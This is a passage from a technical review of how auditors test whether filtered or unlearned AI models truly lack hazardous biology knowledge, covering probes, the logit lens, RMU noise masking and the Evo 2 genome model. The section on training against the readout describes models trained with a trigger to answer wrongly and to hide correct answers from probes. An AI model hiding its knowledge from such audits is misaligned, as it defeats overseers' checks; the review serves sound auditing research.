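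The low scores are better evidence about the models' knowledge of WMDP's topics than about their knowledge of hazardous biology in general, because the filter and the benchmark share a source. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract the blocklist terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's forget set, which includes the papers behind the benchmark's questions. The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in their test data, but most of those documents were papers from the same collection or rewritten versions of them, so it is less certain how well the blocklist works on other kinds of document.

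The unfiltered model has learned little of this material either. O'Brien and colleagues tuned its training only until it passed 50% on the full biology benchmark. If it picks at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer, a score of 36.3% with separately scored answers means that it has learned about 15% of the answers. A probe would have few answers to find even in the unfiltered model, so the filtered and unfiltered models could give similar readings just because the probe is too weak.

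### Evidence from further training

O'Brien and colleagues' main evidence that the knowledge is absent comes from further training. They trained the models on text about the removed topics for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Any model will eventually learn from such text, but one that only suppresses the knowledge should regain it quickly. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text didn't change the filtered models' scores, but it did change the scores of models with the other safeguards. This second result is better evidence of absence, because unrelated text can disturb a mechanism that suppresses knowledge but can hardly teach the missing facts.

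But slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, partly with these same models, that learning speed also depends on properties of the weights unrelated to how much information they hold. *DETER* (2026) compares filtering alone with filtering plus active suppression of the topic during pretraining. At every model size, the actively suppressed models needed more than twice as much further training on medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as the models that were only filtered. Active suppression apparently makes a model slower to learn a subject than filtering alone does, so relearning speed partly measures how hard the model is to teach.

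O'Brien and colleagues also added perturbations to the hidden states, which they had optimised on a small set of other questions to draw out correct answers. This was surprisingly effective on filtered models when the prompt listed the answer options, but it failed when each answer was scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. An auditor of a filtered model could train a linear probe on single question-and-answer pairs to keep it from picking up the same tricks.

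O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology. They used a language model to rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong content, then added the rewritten papers to the training mix. Scores often rose, though the researchers had expected them to fall. They suggest that text that sounds like biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. This is the most likely explanation, since false papers shouldn't teach correct facts. A higher score after such training, and presumably a higher probe accuracy, is weak evidence that the model has learned anything true about the subject.

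In the last of these experiments, the filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They lack facts but, unlike an RMU model, can still process text on the subject normally. This makes a null result easier to interpret. It also provides a check on the probe, because a sound answer probe should succeed when the passage is in the prompt. If it fails then, its failure without the passage is no evidence that the model lacks the answer.

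### Readings that nobody has published

O'Brien and colleagues report no linear probe or logit lens test in their paper's main text. They end the paper by asking, "What does ignorance look like, mechanistically?" and offer their models as a way to find out.

As of December 2026, no later study seems to have published a readout on these models either. Rosati and colleagues used them to study relearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trained its decoders on unlearned models, and Peleg and colleagues used invented authors in place of a filtered model. EleutherAI's researchers helped develop the tuned lens, but they don't appear to have published tuned lens readings that compare the filtered and unfiltered models. A comparison of readouts from the matched models is still only a proposal, but the material for it is public. It includes 101 saved versions of each model from the main training phase and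 11 from the final one, so researchers could also follow how a reading changes during training.

### Recognising a subject without knowing it

Linear probes have been more informative on a different set of filtered language models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject. Biology was one of the subjects the models were meant to retain.

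Rathi and Radford use a small classifier to label every token in the training text as medical or not, then filter the medical tokens by either loss masking or removal. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but excludes them from the training loss. Removal excludes them from the loss too, and replaces each one with a placeholder in the input.

Removal had a much larger effect on medical ability. For the largest model, it worsened the prediction of medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with around 30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering also reduced the correctness of free-text answers to health questions by a factor of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both figures).

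Document filters probably do worse because a document about something else can still contain a few sentences of medicine. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2 as a precedent. Its training documents were in English, but some contained scraps of French, and researchers could get basic French out of the model. A document filter for hazardous biology could leak in the same way even if it classified every document's main topic correctly. Token filters leak too, since their labels are imperfect. Rathi and Radford's classifier scored 0.894 out of 1 on web text, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

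They then trained a linear probe on each model's hidden states to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probe was only slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. So a filtered model can fail medical exams while its hidden states still clearly distinguish medical text from other text, which means a successful topic probe is not evidence that the filter missed medical documents.

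Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the probe only has to separate text the model has learned to predict from text it hasn't. They tested this with a harder task, in which the probe had to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on this task, as one would expect if both subjects were unfamiliar to the filtered models.

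For an audit, probes that make finer distinctions within the removed subject are more useful than probes that detect the subject itself, but they still don't measure whether the model knows facts about it. Neurology and infectious disease, for example, use different words, so a classifier that only counts words would probably separate them quite well.

Information that a probe can find may also be of little use to the model. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, even though the probe had also separated medical from other text well in document-filtered models.

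Rathi and Radford note that a model trained with loss masking may build useful representations of medical tokens that it never learns to produce, because it still reads medical text as context for the words that follow. It could hold some knowledge that its output doesn't express, even though nobody altered it after training. Comparing answer probes on the two kinds of token-filtered model would test this, since both use the same labels and differ only in whether the model reads the medical tokens.

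### Two probes on a filtered genome model

The most direct search for removed knowledge in a filtered model examined Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences to predict the next letter of a genome, much as a language model predicts the next word. As a safety measure, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the 7-billion-parameter version could still help predict properties of viruses that infect humans.

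In one test, Wei and colleagues used mutations whose effects laboratories had already measured. They first tested Evo 2's output by ranking the mutations by the probability the model gave each mutated sequence and comparing this ranking with the measured one. They report the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, and average its absolute value over the datasets.

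The output's average was 0.034. Dropping the sign means that even random scores would average slightly above zero. For a dataset of $n$ independent mutations, the expected value is about

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\rho| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(n-1)}}$$

This comes to roughly 0.015 across the 16 datasets, which each have between about 300 and 42,000 mutations. Evo 2's output therefore showed almost no knowledge of these mutations.

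Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden states, using 400 labelled mutations from each of 14 datasets. They used another 100 from each to choose the layer, then tested the probe on the remaining 148,505, where it reached a correlation of 0.159. When they instead chose the layer by its error on the training data, the correlation was 0.151, so the method of choosing the layer mattered little.

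The other test concerned virulence, meaning how severe a disease a virus causes. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on 37 strains of a single virus and tested it on the other 332 in the dataset. The best layer gave a Pearson correlation of 0.46 between predicted and measured virulence.

As a control, they trained the same probes on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model with the same number of layers and equally long hidden states. The probe on Evo 2 did 52.8% better on mutations and 77% better on virulence, from which the text model's own scores follow:

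| Readout | Mutation effects | Virulence |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2's output | 0.034 | – |
| Linear probe on Evo 2 | 0.159 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe on the text model | about 0.10 | about 0.26 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge during pretraining despite the filter. They stress that the mutation correlations are "modest", that the model's abilities are still limited, and that the results don't show a real-world threat. Based on the squared correlations, the mutation probe accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in the measured ranking, and the virulence probe accounts for about 21% of the variation in measured virulence.

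The paper describes the Evo 2 probe's mutation result as comparable to that of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter. The comparison favours Evo 2, because its probe was trained on 5,600 labelled examples, while the ESM 2 score came from the model's output without any. Probing ESM 2 with the same examples would show how much better an unfiltered model does.

The virulence figure is less certain than the mutation figure. With only 37 training strains, a different selection might have produced a noticeably different score. Choosing the best layer using the test strains also raises the score somewhat, as it does for the text model. If the 332 test strains were independent, the margin of error around 0.46 would run from about 0.37 to 0.54, but many are closely related, so the true margin is wider.

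### Explaining the Evo 2 results

Few of the excluded genomes seem to have slipped through the filter, since Evo 2 at first predicted similar sequences poorly and improved sharply when Wei and colleagues trained it further on data of the excluded kind. Some leakage is still likely, partly because animal genomes contain remnants of ancient viral infections, which a filter for viral genomes doesn't remove. The further training gives a stronger reason to doubt that leakage produced the probe results. It raised the output's mutation score from 0.034 to 0.164, but the mutation probe's score hardly changed and the best virulence score rose by only 5%. If the probes had relied on a few viral genomes that the filter missed, training on many more should have improved their scores.

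The permitted data is a more plausible source. Living things share a genetic code and many constraints on how proteins work, so a model trained on other genomes may represent features that also help predict what happens in a virus. This is latent information in the sense introduced earlier, and some of it could be hazardous. Rosati and colleagues show with a theorem that, in general, complete filtering makes the weights independent of the excluded dataset, but the permitted data can still support the same task. A stricter filter against viral genomes would do little to remove this kind of knowledge.

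The retrained image classifiers mentioned earlier are a similar case. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports that after one unlearning method, a linear probe recognised the forgotten class 46.0% of the time, which it describes as close to the figure for a retrained model. Guessing among the ten classes would be right about 10% of the time.

The probes may also have learned much of the task from their own labels. Probes on the hidden states of the text model, which was trained on ordinary text, reached about 65% of Evo 2's correlation for mutations and 57% for virulence. A probe can therefore perform well above chance using hidden states from a model that learned little or nothing about genomes, presumably by relying on surface features of the sequence, such as its length or its similarity to a labelled example. The percentages don't measure how much of Evo 2's result came from the labels, because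 correlations don't divide neatly into shares.

Similarity between strains is a particular problem in the virulence test, because a random split puts close relatives in both the training and test sets. Related strains tend to have similar virulence, so a probe can do well by matching a new strain to the labelled strains it resembles. A model of genomes should represent this resemblance better than a text model does. Wei and colleagues consider a similar objection, that genetic differences between groups can inflate a prediction score. They reply that the original criticism concerned yes-or-no predictions about single human mutations, whereas they predict a number for a whole viral genome. But relatives resemble each other in virulence with either kind of label, so holding out whole groups of related strains would answer the objection better.

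The mutation test has a milder version of the problem. All 14 datasets appear in both training and testing, so the probe may have learned from the 400 labelled mutations in each which parts of that protein tolerate change. The datasets also come from experiments with different typical values, so the correlation should be calculated within each dataset. A pooled correlation would partly reflect how well the probe distinguishes the experiments.

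The results fit a combination of label learning and inference from permitted genomes, with leakage contributing little if anything. They don't show how much each of the first two contributes. Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the hidden states contain useful information is reasonable, since Evo 2 clearly beat the text model in both tests. Their results are much weaker evidence that the filter failed to remove what it targeted.

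### Controls that would separate the explanations

The text model is a useful but imperfect control. It was built for words, so it splits a genome into irregular chunks of letters, and changing one letter can shift the chunk boundaries. Evo 2 reads one letter at a time, which may account for some of its advantage. Running the same probe on a copy of Evo 2 with random weights would remove this difference, because both networks would read the sequence in the same way. If the random copy scored close to 0.159 or 0.46, the labels and the architecture would explain nearly all of the probe's performance.

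As a simpler control, researchers could leave out the network and fit the same regression to basic statistics of each sequence, such as its length and the frequency of each short run of letters, or predict each strain's virulence from that of its nearest labelled relative. If the probe on Evo 2's hidden states had beaten these baselines on held-out groups of strains, it would be much harder to argue that the probe had only learned from its labels.

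Neither control can distinguish leakage from inference, because either one would make the trained model outperform the baseline. Researchers would also need an unfiltered twin, a model that differs from Evo 2 only in having trained on the excluded genomes as well. If the twin's probe scores were no higher, the excluded data would add nothing the probe could use, and leakage would be irrelevant. If they were higher, the filter would have removed something useful, but Evo 2's remaining signal could still come from either leakage or inference. Comparing models trained with filters of different strengths would then help, because leaked knowledge should shrink as the filter gets stricter, while knowledge inferred from other genomes should mostly remain. This comparison would still be imperfect, because stricter filters also remove more of the harmless data that supports inference.

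Wei and colleagues did not test a version of Evo 2 pretrained on unfiltered data. As a rough substitute, they trained Evo 2 further on the excluded data, and its probe scores barely changed. This suggests that a version pretrained on unfiltered data would score little better. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues have already trained an unfiltered version and versions with a range of filters.

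## How knowledge can escape a readout

An auditor whose readouts find nothing may conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. The RMU model shows that this conclusion can be wrong.

Write $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ for the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$ when the model processes the prompt $x$. An audit tries a set of prompts $X$, a set $P$ of layers and tokens, and a set of readouts $G$. A null result means that

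$$g\big(h_{\ell,t}(x)\big)\ \text{does no better than the baseline for all}\ x\in X,\ (\ell,t)\in P,\ g\in G$$

One successful combination is enough to show that the weights hold a fact, but no audit can try every input. The argument from a null result to absent knowledge therefore needs four premises:

- the prompts evoke the knowledge;
- it reaches the layers and tokens that the auditor examines;
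- it has a form that the readouts can use;
- nothing else in the hidden state masks it.

Researchers have found cases in which each of them fails.

### Noise in the RMU model

In the best-documented false null, masking caused the logit lens and probes to score near chance on models altered with RMU or its early form. Without changing the RMU model's weights, Łucki and colleagues raised its biology score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%.

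In 2024, two researchers compared the hidden states of the RMU model with those of the original. On hazardous prompts, the hidden states were similar up to layer 7, where RMU's training loss applies. From there on they differed dramatically, and the RMU model's vectors were suddenly much longer. Their explanation was that the RMU model was, in effect, adding a large vector of noise to the residual stream whenever the prompt looked hazardous, and then writing gibberish.

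If the noise were the same for every question, it would not defeat a trained probe by itself, because the constant $b$ in the probe's formula could cancel it. The greater damage probably happens in the layers that follow. Each layer of Zephyr-7B rescales the hidden state to a standard length before using it. If the noise is $k$ times as long as the original hidden state and at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks the original part to

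$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

of its usual size. With $k = 10$, about a tenth is left, and the later layers receive nearly the same input for every question. A probe on one of those layers probably finds nothing because the model never got as far as computing the answer. The lens has a further problem. Constant noise adds the same amounts to the logits of A, B, C and D on every question, so the lens may keep choosing the same letter.

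The 2024 comparison attributed about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score to the noise, and the rest to deeper changes. Łucki and colleagues later recovered all of the lost biology score, which shows that the deeper changes had not removed the biology knowledge either.

Masking does make the knowledge harder to extract. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) measures this with the adversarial compression ratio, the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that a search finds to produce it. For WMDP's biology material, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original Zephyr-7B, 1.58 for an NPO model and 1.25 for the RMU model. At the median, the RMU model needed a prompt about twice as long as the original did for the same amount of text. But the ratio depends on how good the search is. Łucki and colleagues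 warn that noise like RMU's easily disrupts a standard prompt search, so even this result may overstate how much knowledge RMU removed.

### A lie detector that reads RMU as erasure

A similar null result appeared again in September 2026. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic method that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. For a four-option question $q$, let $h_\ell(q,j)$ be the hidden state at the last token of option $j$, and let $c$ be the correct option. Over a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly, the method averages the difference between the correct option and the other three:

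$$w_\ell = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\Big(h_\ell(q,c) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq c}h_\ell(q,j)\Big)$$

On a new question, the probe picks the option whose hidden state has the largest dot product with $w_\ell$. In eight models instructed to answer wrongly, it picked the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. In a model trained to answer properly only after a password, it did so 93% of the time. On questions whose answers the eight models didn't know, it was correct 28% to 40% of the time.

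Unlearning with RMU lowered the readout's accuracy on Gemma 2 9B from 85% to 39%, close to its 35% on unknown questions. On an RMU version of Zephyr-7B made by others, accuracy fell from 91% to 46%. Dingeto concludes that the readout can distinguish a model that will not answer from one that cannot.

That conclusion is doubtful, at least for Zephyr-7B. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it while the weights stay fixed, even if further training may bring some of it back. But Łucki and colleagues raised the biology score of an RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 29.9% to 53.9% by changing only its input, so by Dingeto's definition much of that knowledge was concealed rather than erased.

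Dingeto also found that the effect was specific to the subject. After RMU training on cybersecurity alone, accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell to 34%, while biology and chemistry remained readable at 68% and 51%, so the readout still worked on the altered model. But RMU is meant to add noise only to prompts on the target subject, so masking the cybersecurity knowledge would produce the same pattern as erasing it.

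### The wrong layer, token or scale

Readouts can also miss knowledge in models with unaltered weights. When Gemma 2 9B was instructed to answer wrongly, Dingeto's method found 85% of the correct options at layer 24. In the early layers, it did no better than on questions whose answers the model didn't know, and in the last layers its accuracy fell back towards that level. Accuracy also depended on the choice of token, and was 85% at the last token of each option, 79% with an average over the option's tokens, and 53% at its first token. An auditor who examined only the last few layers could easily have reported a null result for a model that knew the answers.

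A few very large entries in the hidden state can also hide knowledge from a readout, because they dominate a dot product even if the information about the answer is in the smaller entries. On Gemma 3, the method identified 38.9% of the correct options before Dingeto rescaled every entry to have the same spread, and 73.5% afterwards. Auditors can guard against these failures by standardising the hidden states, then testing every layer and several tokens.

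### Memorised facts that a name does not bring up

Knowledge is harder to guard against when only a particular kind of text brings it into the hidden state. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and a city of work that depended on the employer. The other attributes were chosen at random, so a model could not infer someone's employer from their university and had to memorise it. In the simplest version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order.

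A model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on these biographies, correctly predicted the first token of each attribute in them more than 99% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Its average accuracy was 9.7%, and most of that came from birth dates, which directly followed the name in the biographies. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, failed in the same way.

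To find out why, they trained linear probes on the last layer at six points in each biography, just before each attribute. The probes could also slightly adjust the model's input vectors. Accuracy for the employer was about 2% at the first four points, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common answer. It rose to 99.5% at the token just before the employer. An auditor who probed near the person's name would have concluded that the model had not stored anyone's employer, although it could recite every biography.

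Allen-Zhu and Li think that the model had tied the employer to all the text before it, learning roughly that the person born on this date who studied this subject at this university works for this company. A more flexible probe might not have helped much more than the linear one, because the employer may not have been encoded at the name in any form. When they also allowed small changes inside the model, the probe's accuracy hardly improved.

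More varied training text solved the problem. With five biographies per person, each reworded and with its sentences shuffled, the probes reached nearly 100% accuracy for every attribute at the first point, and accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%. Accuracy on the questions was 41% with rewording alone and 70% with shuffling alone.

The variety could also come from text about other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li added varied biographies of another 100,000 people, accuracy on the people whose biographies were not varied rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra text apparently has to resemble the text that contains the facts.

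### Prompts that do not evoke the knowledge

These models were small and their training text was artificial, but current commercial models have a milder version of the same problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can complete the original passage, cut off just before the answer, or can answer a question that follows the passage. They count it as known only if the model can answer four questions about it without the passage, including two that give the answer and ask for the subject.

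Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Although nobody had trained them to hide these facts, the models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason step by step first.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success in two tasks but as known only after four in four. A model that answered each question correctly 92% of the time, independently of the others, would count as knowing only 72% of the facts. The 116-word average passage may also help a model guess. The comparison between popular and rare facts is more convincing because the same definitions apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3%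 of the rare ones.

Even when a model fails to answer a question, the question may bring the answer into its hidden state, where a probe can find it. *Inside-Out* (2025) scores a model's knowledge of a question by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and counting how often the correct one ranks higher. Rankings based on the models' internal computations beat rankings based on output probabilities by a relative 40% on average. In some cases, a model ranked the answers perfectly internally but never produced the correct one in 1,000 attempts. A readout works well in such cases and fails only when the prompt doesn't start the recall at all. Outside researchers can't check how many of Gemini 3 Pro's and GPT-5's recall failures a probe would catch, because the models' weights are not public.

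Question format also matters. Most of the 13 models answered reverse questions less often than direct ones, but when Calderon and colleagues listed the possible answers, the reverse questions were no harder. Seeing the correct answer among the options apparently helps a model recognise it. WMDP's multiple-choice format has this advantage for an audit, though it also allows shortcuts.

### Looking in the weights

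Auditors who worry that their prompts fail to evoke a fact can look for it in the weights instead. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, start from the fact that the output of an MLP is a weighted sum:

$$o_\ell = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ are part of the weights, so they are the same for every prompt. The coefficients $m_j$ depend on the prompt and set how much of each vector the layer adds to the residual stream. If a prompt leaves $m_j$ near zero, a readout of the hidden states can't detect $v_j$, even though the vector is still in the model.

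Hong and colleagues multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with a hidden state, and list the 200 tokens with the highest scores. A list that includes "Harry", "Hog" and "wand" suggests that the vector relates to Harry Potter. They searched two open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B, each with about 352,000 such vectors. GPT-4 rated the lists, and the researchers reviewed the best ones by hand. They then damaged each candidate vector and kept the 285 for which the damage changed the model's answers mainly on the matching concept.

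Most unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors. After gradient difference, NPO or standard RMU, the average cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.999. The coefficients changed more. For ten concepts in the Llama model, the average coefficient on related questions fell from 2.50 to 2.14 after gradient difference and to 1.42 after DPO. Most of the prompts meant to bypass the unlearning raised the average again. The vectors stay in the weights but the model uses them less, as expected from suppression.

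The RMU figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because RMU usually edits three early layers, while the Llama vectors are all in layers 12 to 27. The vectors might have stayed the same whatever happened to the knowledge. A vector also shows only that the model associates certain words with a concept, which a data-filtered model may do too.

Finding no vector for a concept is also weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Damaging a single vector in the Llama model reduced the overlap with the model's original answers to 0.53 on the matching concept and 0.95 on others, so much of the knowledge was probably stored elsewhere. Hong and colleagues note that they examined only MLP layers and that models may store rare knowledge more subtly. This seriously limits the method's use in searching for a leaked fact about hazardous biology.

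### Training against the readout

So far, the readouts have failed by accident or as a side effect. A developer can also train a model to give a null result, by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{readout}}$$

The second term is small when the readout detects nothing, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training can reduce this term by removing the knowledge, or by moving it to a place or form that the readout does not detect. Both changes produce the same null result, so it is weak evidence of which one happened.

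Dingeto tested a model trained to answer correctly after a trigger, to answer wrongly without it, and to keep the readout from finding the correct answer. With $\lambda = 2$, the model still answered 71.4% of questions correctly after the trigger. Without the trigger, the readout identified only 34% of the correct options, against 31% for unknown questions. Other readouts, including a nonlinear one, did no better. Yet without the trigger the model chose the correct option only 11% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must still have been computing the correct answer in order to avoid it.

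This kind of evasion requires some tuning of $\lambda$. The readout still found 77% of the correct options with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 68% with $\lambda = 1$, while with $\lambda = 3$ the model could no longer answer even after the trigger. Dingeto had earlier reported that a readout with a fixed direction still worked after the training, but retracted this after testing it on separate questions, where its accuracy was 36.7% instead of 68.1%. The paper therefore limits its safety claims to models that nobody has trained to evade the readout.

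Both PARS and the defence against the logit lens by Patil and colleagues involve this kind of training. A milder form of the problem can arise without such training. If a developer makes fifty unlearned models and releases the one with the lowest probe score, that model may be the one whose knowledge the probe was worst at finding.

### Routes open in a filtered model

Two of these routes are unlikely in a data-filtered model that nobody has altered since pretraining. Its training loss contained no readout, so nothing rewarded the model for evading one, and nothing trained it to add noise to hazardous prompts in particular. Some ordinary models, such as Gemma 3, have very large entries in their hidden states, but these should affect readings on harmless subjects too, where an auditor can notice them. Both routes can become more likely if the developer later trains the model to refuse, combines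 filtering with active suppression as in *DETER*, or chooses between filters by their probe scores. It is therefore best to take the readings at the end of pretraining, before the developer adds any other safeguard.

The remaining routes don't require any intent to hide knowledge. An auditor can examine the wrong layer or token in any model. Prompts and probes also tend to miss a fact that got past a filter, because the filter has removed most of the text about it and the few remaining documents may all word it the same way.

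However, the weights must first hold such a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their 124-million-parameter model on its biographies 540 times, while O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on most of the text only once or a little more. A single stray document will therefore usually leave little in the weights. A page with many copies on the web is more concerning, because the copies repeat a fact without varying its wording. Harmless papers in a similar style might offset this, just as varied biographies of some people made the unvaried biographies of others easier to use.

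Knowledge is more likely to escape a readout in a larger model. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the share of Wikipedia facts that Gemma 3 failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and a larger share of the bigger models' errors came from facts they had stored but could not recall. The filtered models available to researchers today have at most 6.9 billion parameters, so a readout may miss more leaked knowledge in a larger filtered model than it does in these.

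An auditor could look for such facts by prompting the model with passages in the style of the removed documents, cut off before the key statement, and reading the hidden states at every token. These prompts would be closer to the conditions under which the model might have learned the fact. They would also give the model more clues, so a correct reading could come from inference rather than recall.

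How much a missed fact matters depends on which prompts can elicit it. If only the original document can, the fact adds little risk of misuse, since anyone who has the document doesn't need the model, but it would still be false to claim that the model never learned it. Milder recall failures are more of a practical concern, because a user may be able to get an answer that a probe on a single short question would miss. In models built to reason step by step, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly.

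## How strongly a null result supports a claim of ignorance

A null result is evidence that a model lacks knowledge only to the extent that the readout would have found the knowledge if the weights held it. Auditors can express the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a null result if the knowledge is absent divided by its probability if the knowledge is suppressed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for arguing that complex systems are safe, traces this way of weighing evidence to the wartime codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good used the logarithm of the ratio, which is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way.

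### From a null result to a probability

The ratio multiplies the odds that the auditor held before the test:

$$\frac{P(\text{absent}\,|\,\text{null})}{P(\text{suppressed}\,|\,\text{null})} = \frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{suppressed})}\times\frac{P(\text{null}\,|\,\text{absent})}{P(\text{null}\,|\,\text{suppressed})}$$

Suppose a readout gives a null result on 95% of models that lack the knowledge and on 50% of models that suppress it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so an auditor who began with even odds would put the probability of absence at 66% after a null result. If the readout gave a null result on only 5% of the models that suppress the knowledge, the ratio would be 19 and the probability 95%.

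The starting odds matter just as much. For a data-filtered model with good records of the filtering, odds of 9 to 1 that the knowledge is absent might be reasonable. For an unlearned model, 1 to 9 might be fairer, because it was trained on the material and researchers have often recovered such knowledge from unlearned models. These odds are illustrative too.

| Starting odds of absence | Before the test | After a null, ratio 1.9 | After a null, ratio 19 |
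|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 (unlearned model) | 10% | 17% | 68% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 66% | 95% |
| 9 to 1 (documented filtering) | 90% | 94% | 99% |

When filtering is documented, the records alone justify a 90% probability that the model lacks the knowledge, and a null result on the weak test raises it only to about 94%. An auditor who reported only the final figure would make the readout look far more informative than it is.

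A 50% miss rate can be an average of very different cases. The logit lens finds much of the knowledge that refusal training suppresses, but RMU hides knowledge from it. If half of the plausible ways to suppress knowledge resemble refusal training, with a 5% miss rate, and half resemble RMU, with a 95% miss rate, the logit lens misses 50% overall. The strength of a null result therefore depends on which kinds of suppression the auditor considers plausible. For an unaltered data-filtered model, the main worry is that a fact got through the filter and the prompts fail to evoke it, so the miss rate depends largely on the quality of the prompts.

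A weak test can still give strong evidence when it finds something. In the first example, the readout detects knowledge in 50% of the models that suppress it and gives a false positive in 5% of those that lack it. A positive result therefore favours suppression by 10 to 1, but a null result favours absence by only 1.9 to 1.

The calculation works best for one fact or a narrow topic, because a model can lose some facts and keep others. Lee, Kim and Jo report this for a model trained to answer TOFU's questions with "I don't know". On their scale, 0 means intact and 1 means erased to the level of a reference model. Yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, but questions about names, book titles and other details all scored below 0.05, so a null result on the yes-or-no questions would have been poor evidence about the rest.

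### Measured error rates

Researchers have begun to measure how well such tests separate models with and without the knowledge. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) assembled 30 small models trained on varied texts containing the facts in TOFU's forget set, such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 trained on similar texts without those facts. They call a measure faithful if it separates the two groups, and score the separation by AUC.

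Their measures used only the models' outputs. Lee, Kim and Jo applied the same test to readouts of the models' internals, each of which compares the audited model with a reference model. An AUC doesn't give a likelihood ratio directly, but a rough conversion is possible if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart and the threshold lies halfway between them, then

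$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\Phi(d/2)}{\Phi(-d/2)}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| Readout | AUC | Approximate ratio for a null |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.971 | 10 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 5.6 |
| Sensitivity of the weights to the forget set | 0.712 | 1.9 |
| Overall similarity of hidden states to the reference model's | 0.648 | 1.5 |

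These ratios are probably too generous for an audit, because nobody had tried to suppress the knowledge in the 30 models that had it. An auditor needs to distinguish models that lack the knowledge from models in which it has been suppressed, and the table doesn't make that comparison. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which evaluates unlearning in models that take images as well as text, defines faithfulness in the same way and so has the same limitation.

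In one example, Lee, Kim and Jo examined a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer, in this case an author's genre. The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, but activation patching gave only 0.209. Activation patching passes the altered hidden states through the original model's later layers, which can still extract an answer that unlearning has moved to directions the lens doesn't read.

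In the lens readings at layer 13, the log-probability of the answer was 2.465 lower in the unlearned model than in the original, but only 0.926 lower in the reference model, which never learned the fact. If unlearning had only removed the fact, the unlearned model's log-probability shouldn't be so far below the reference model's.

Dorna and colleagues also tried probing as a stress test for unlearned models, but the scores were low on every measure and showed little pattern. If a readout detects little in any model, a null result from it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

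### Null results from similar readouts

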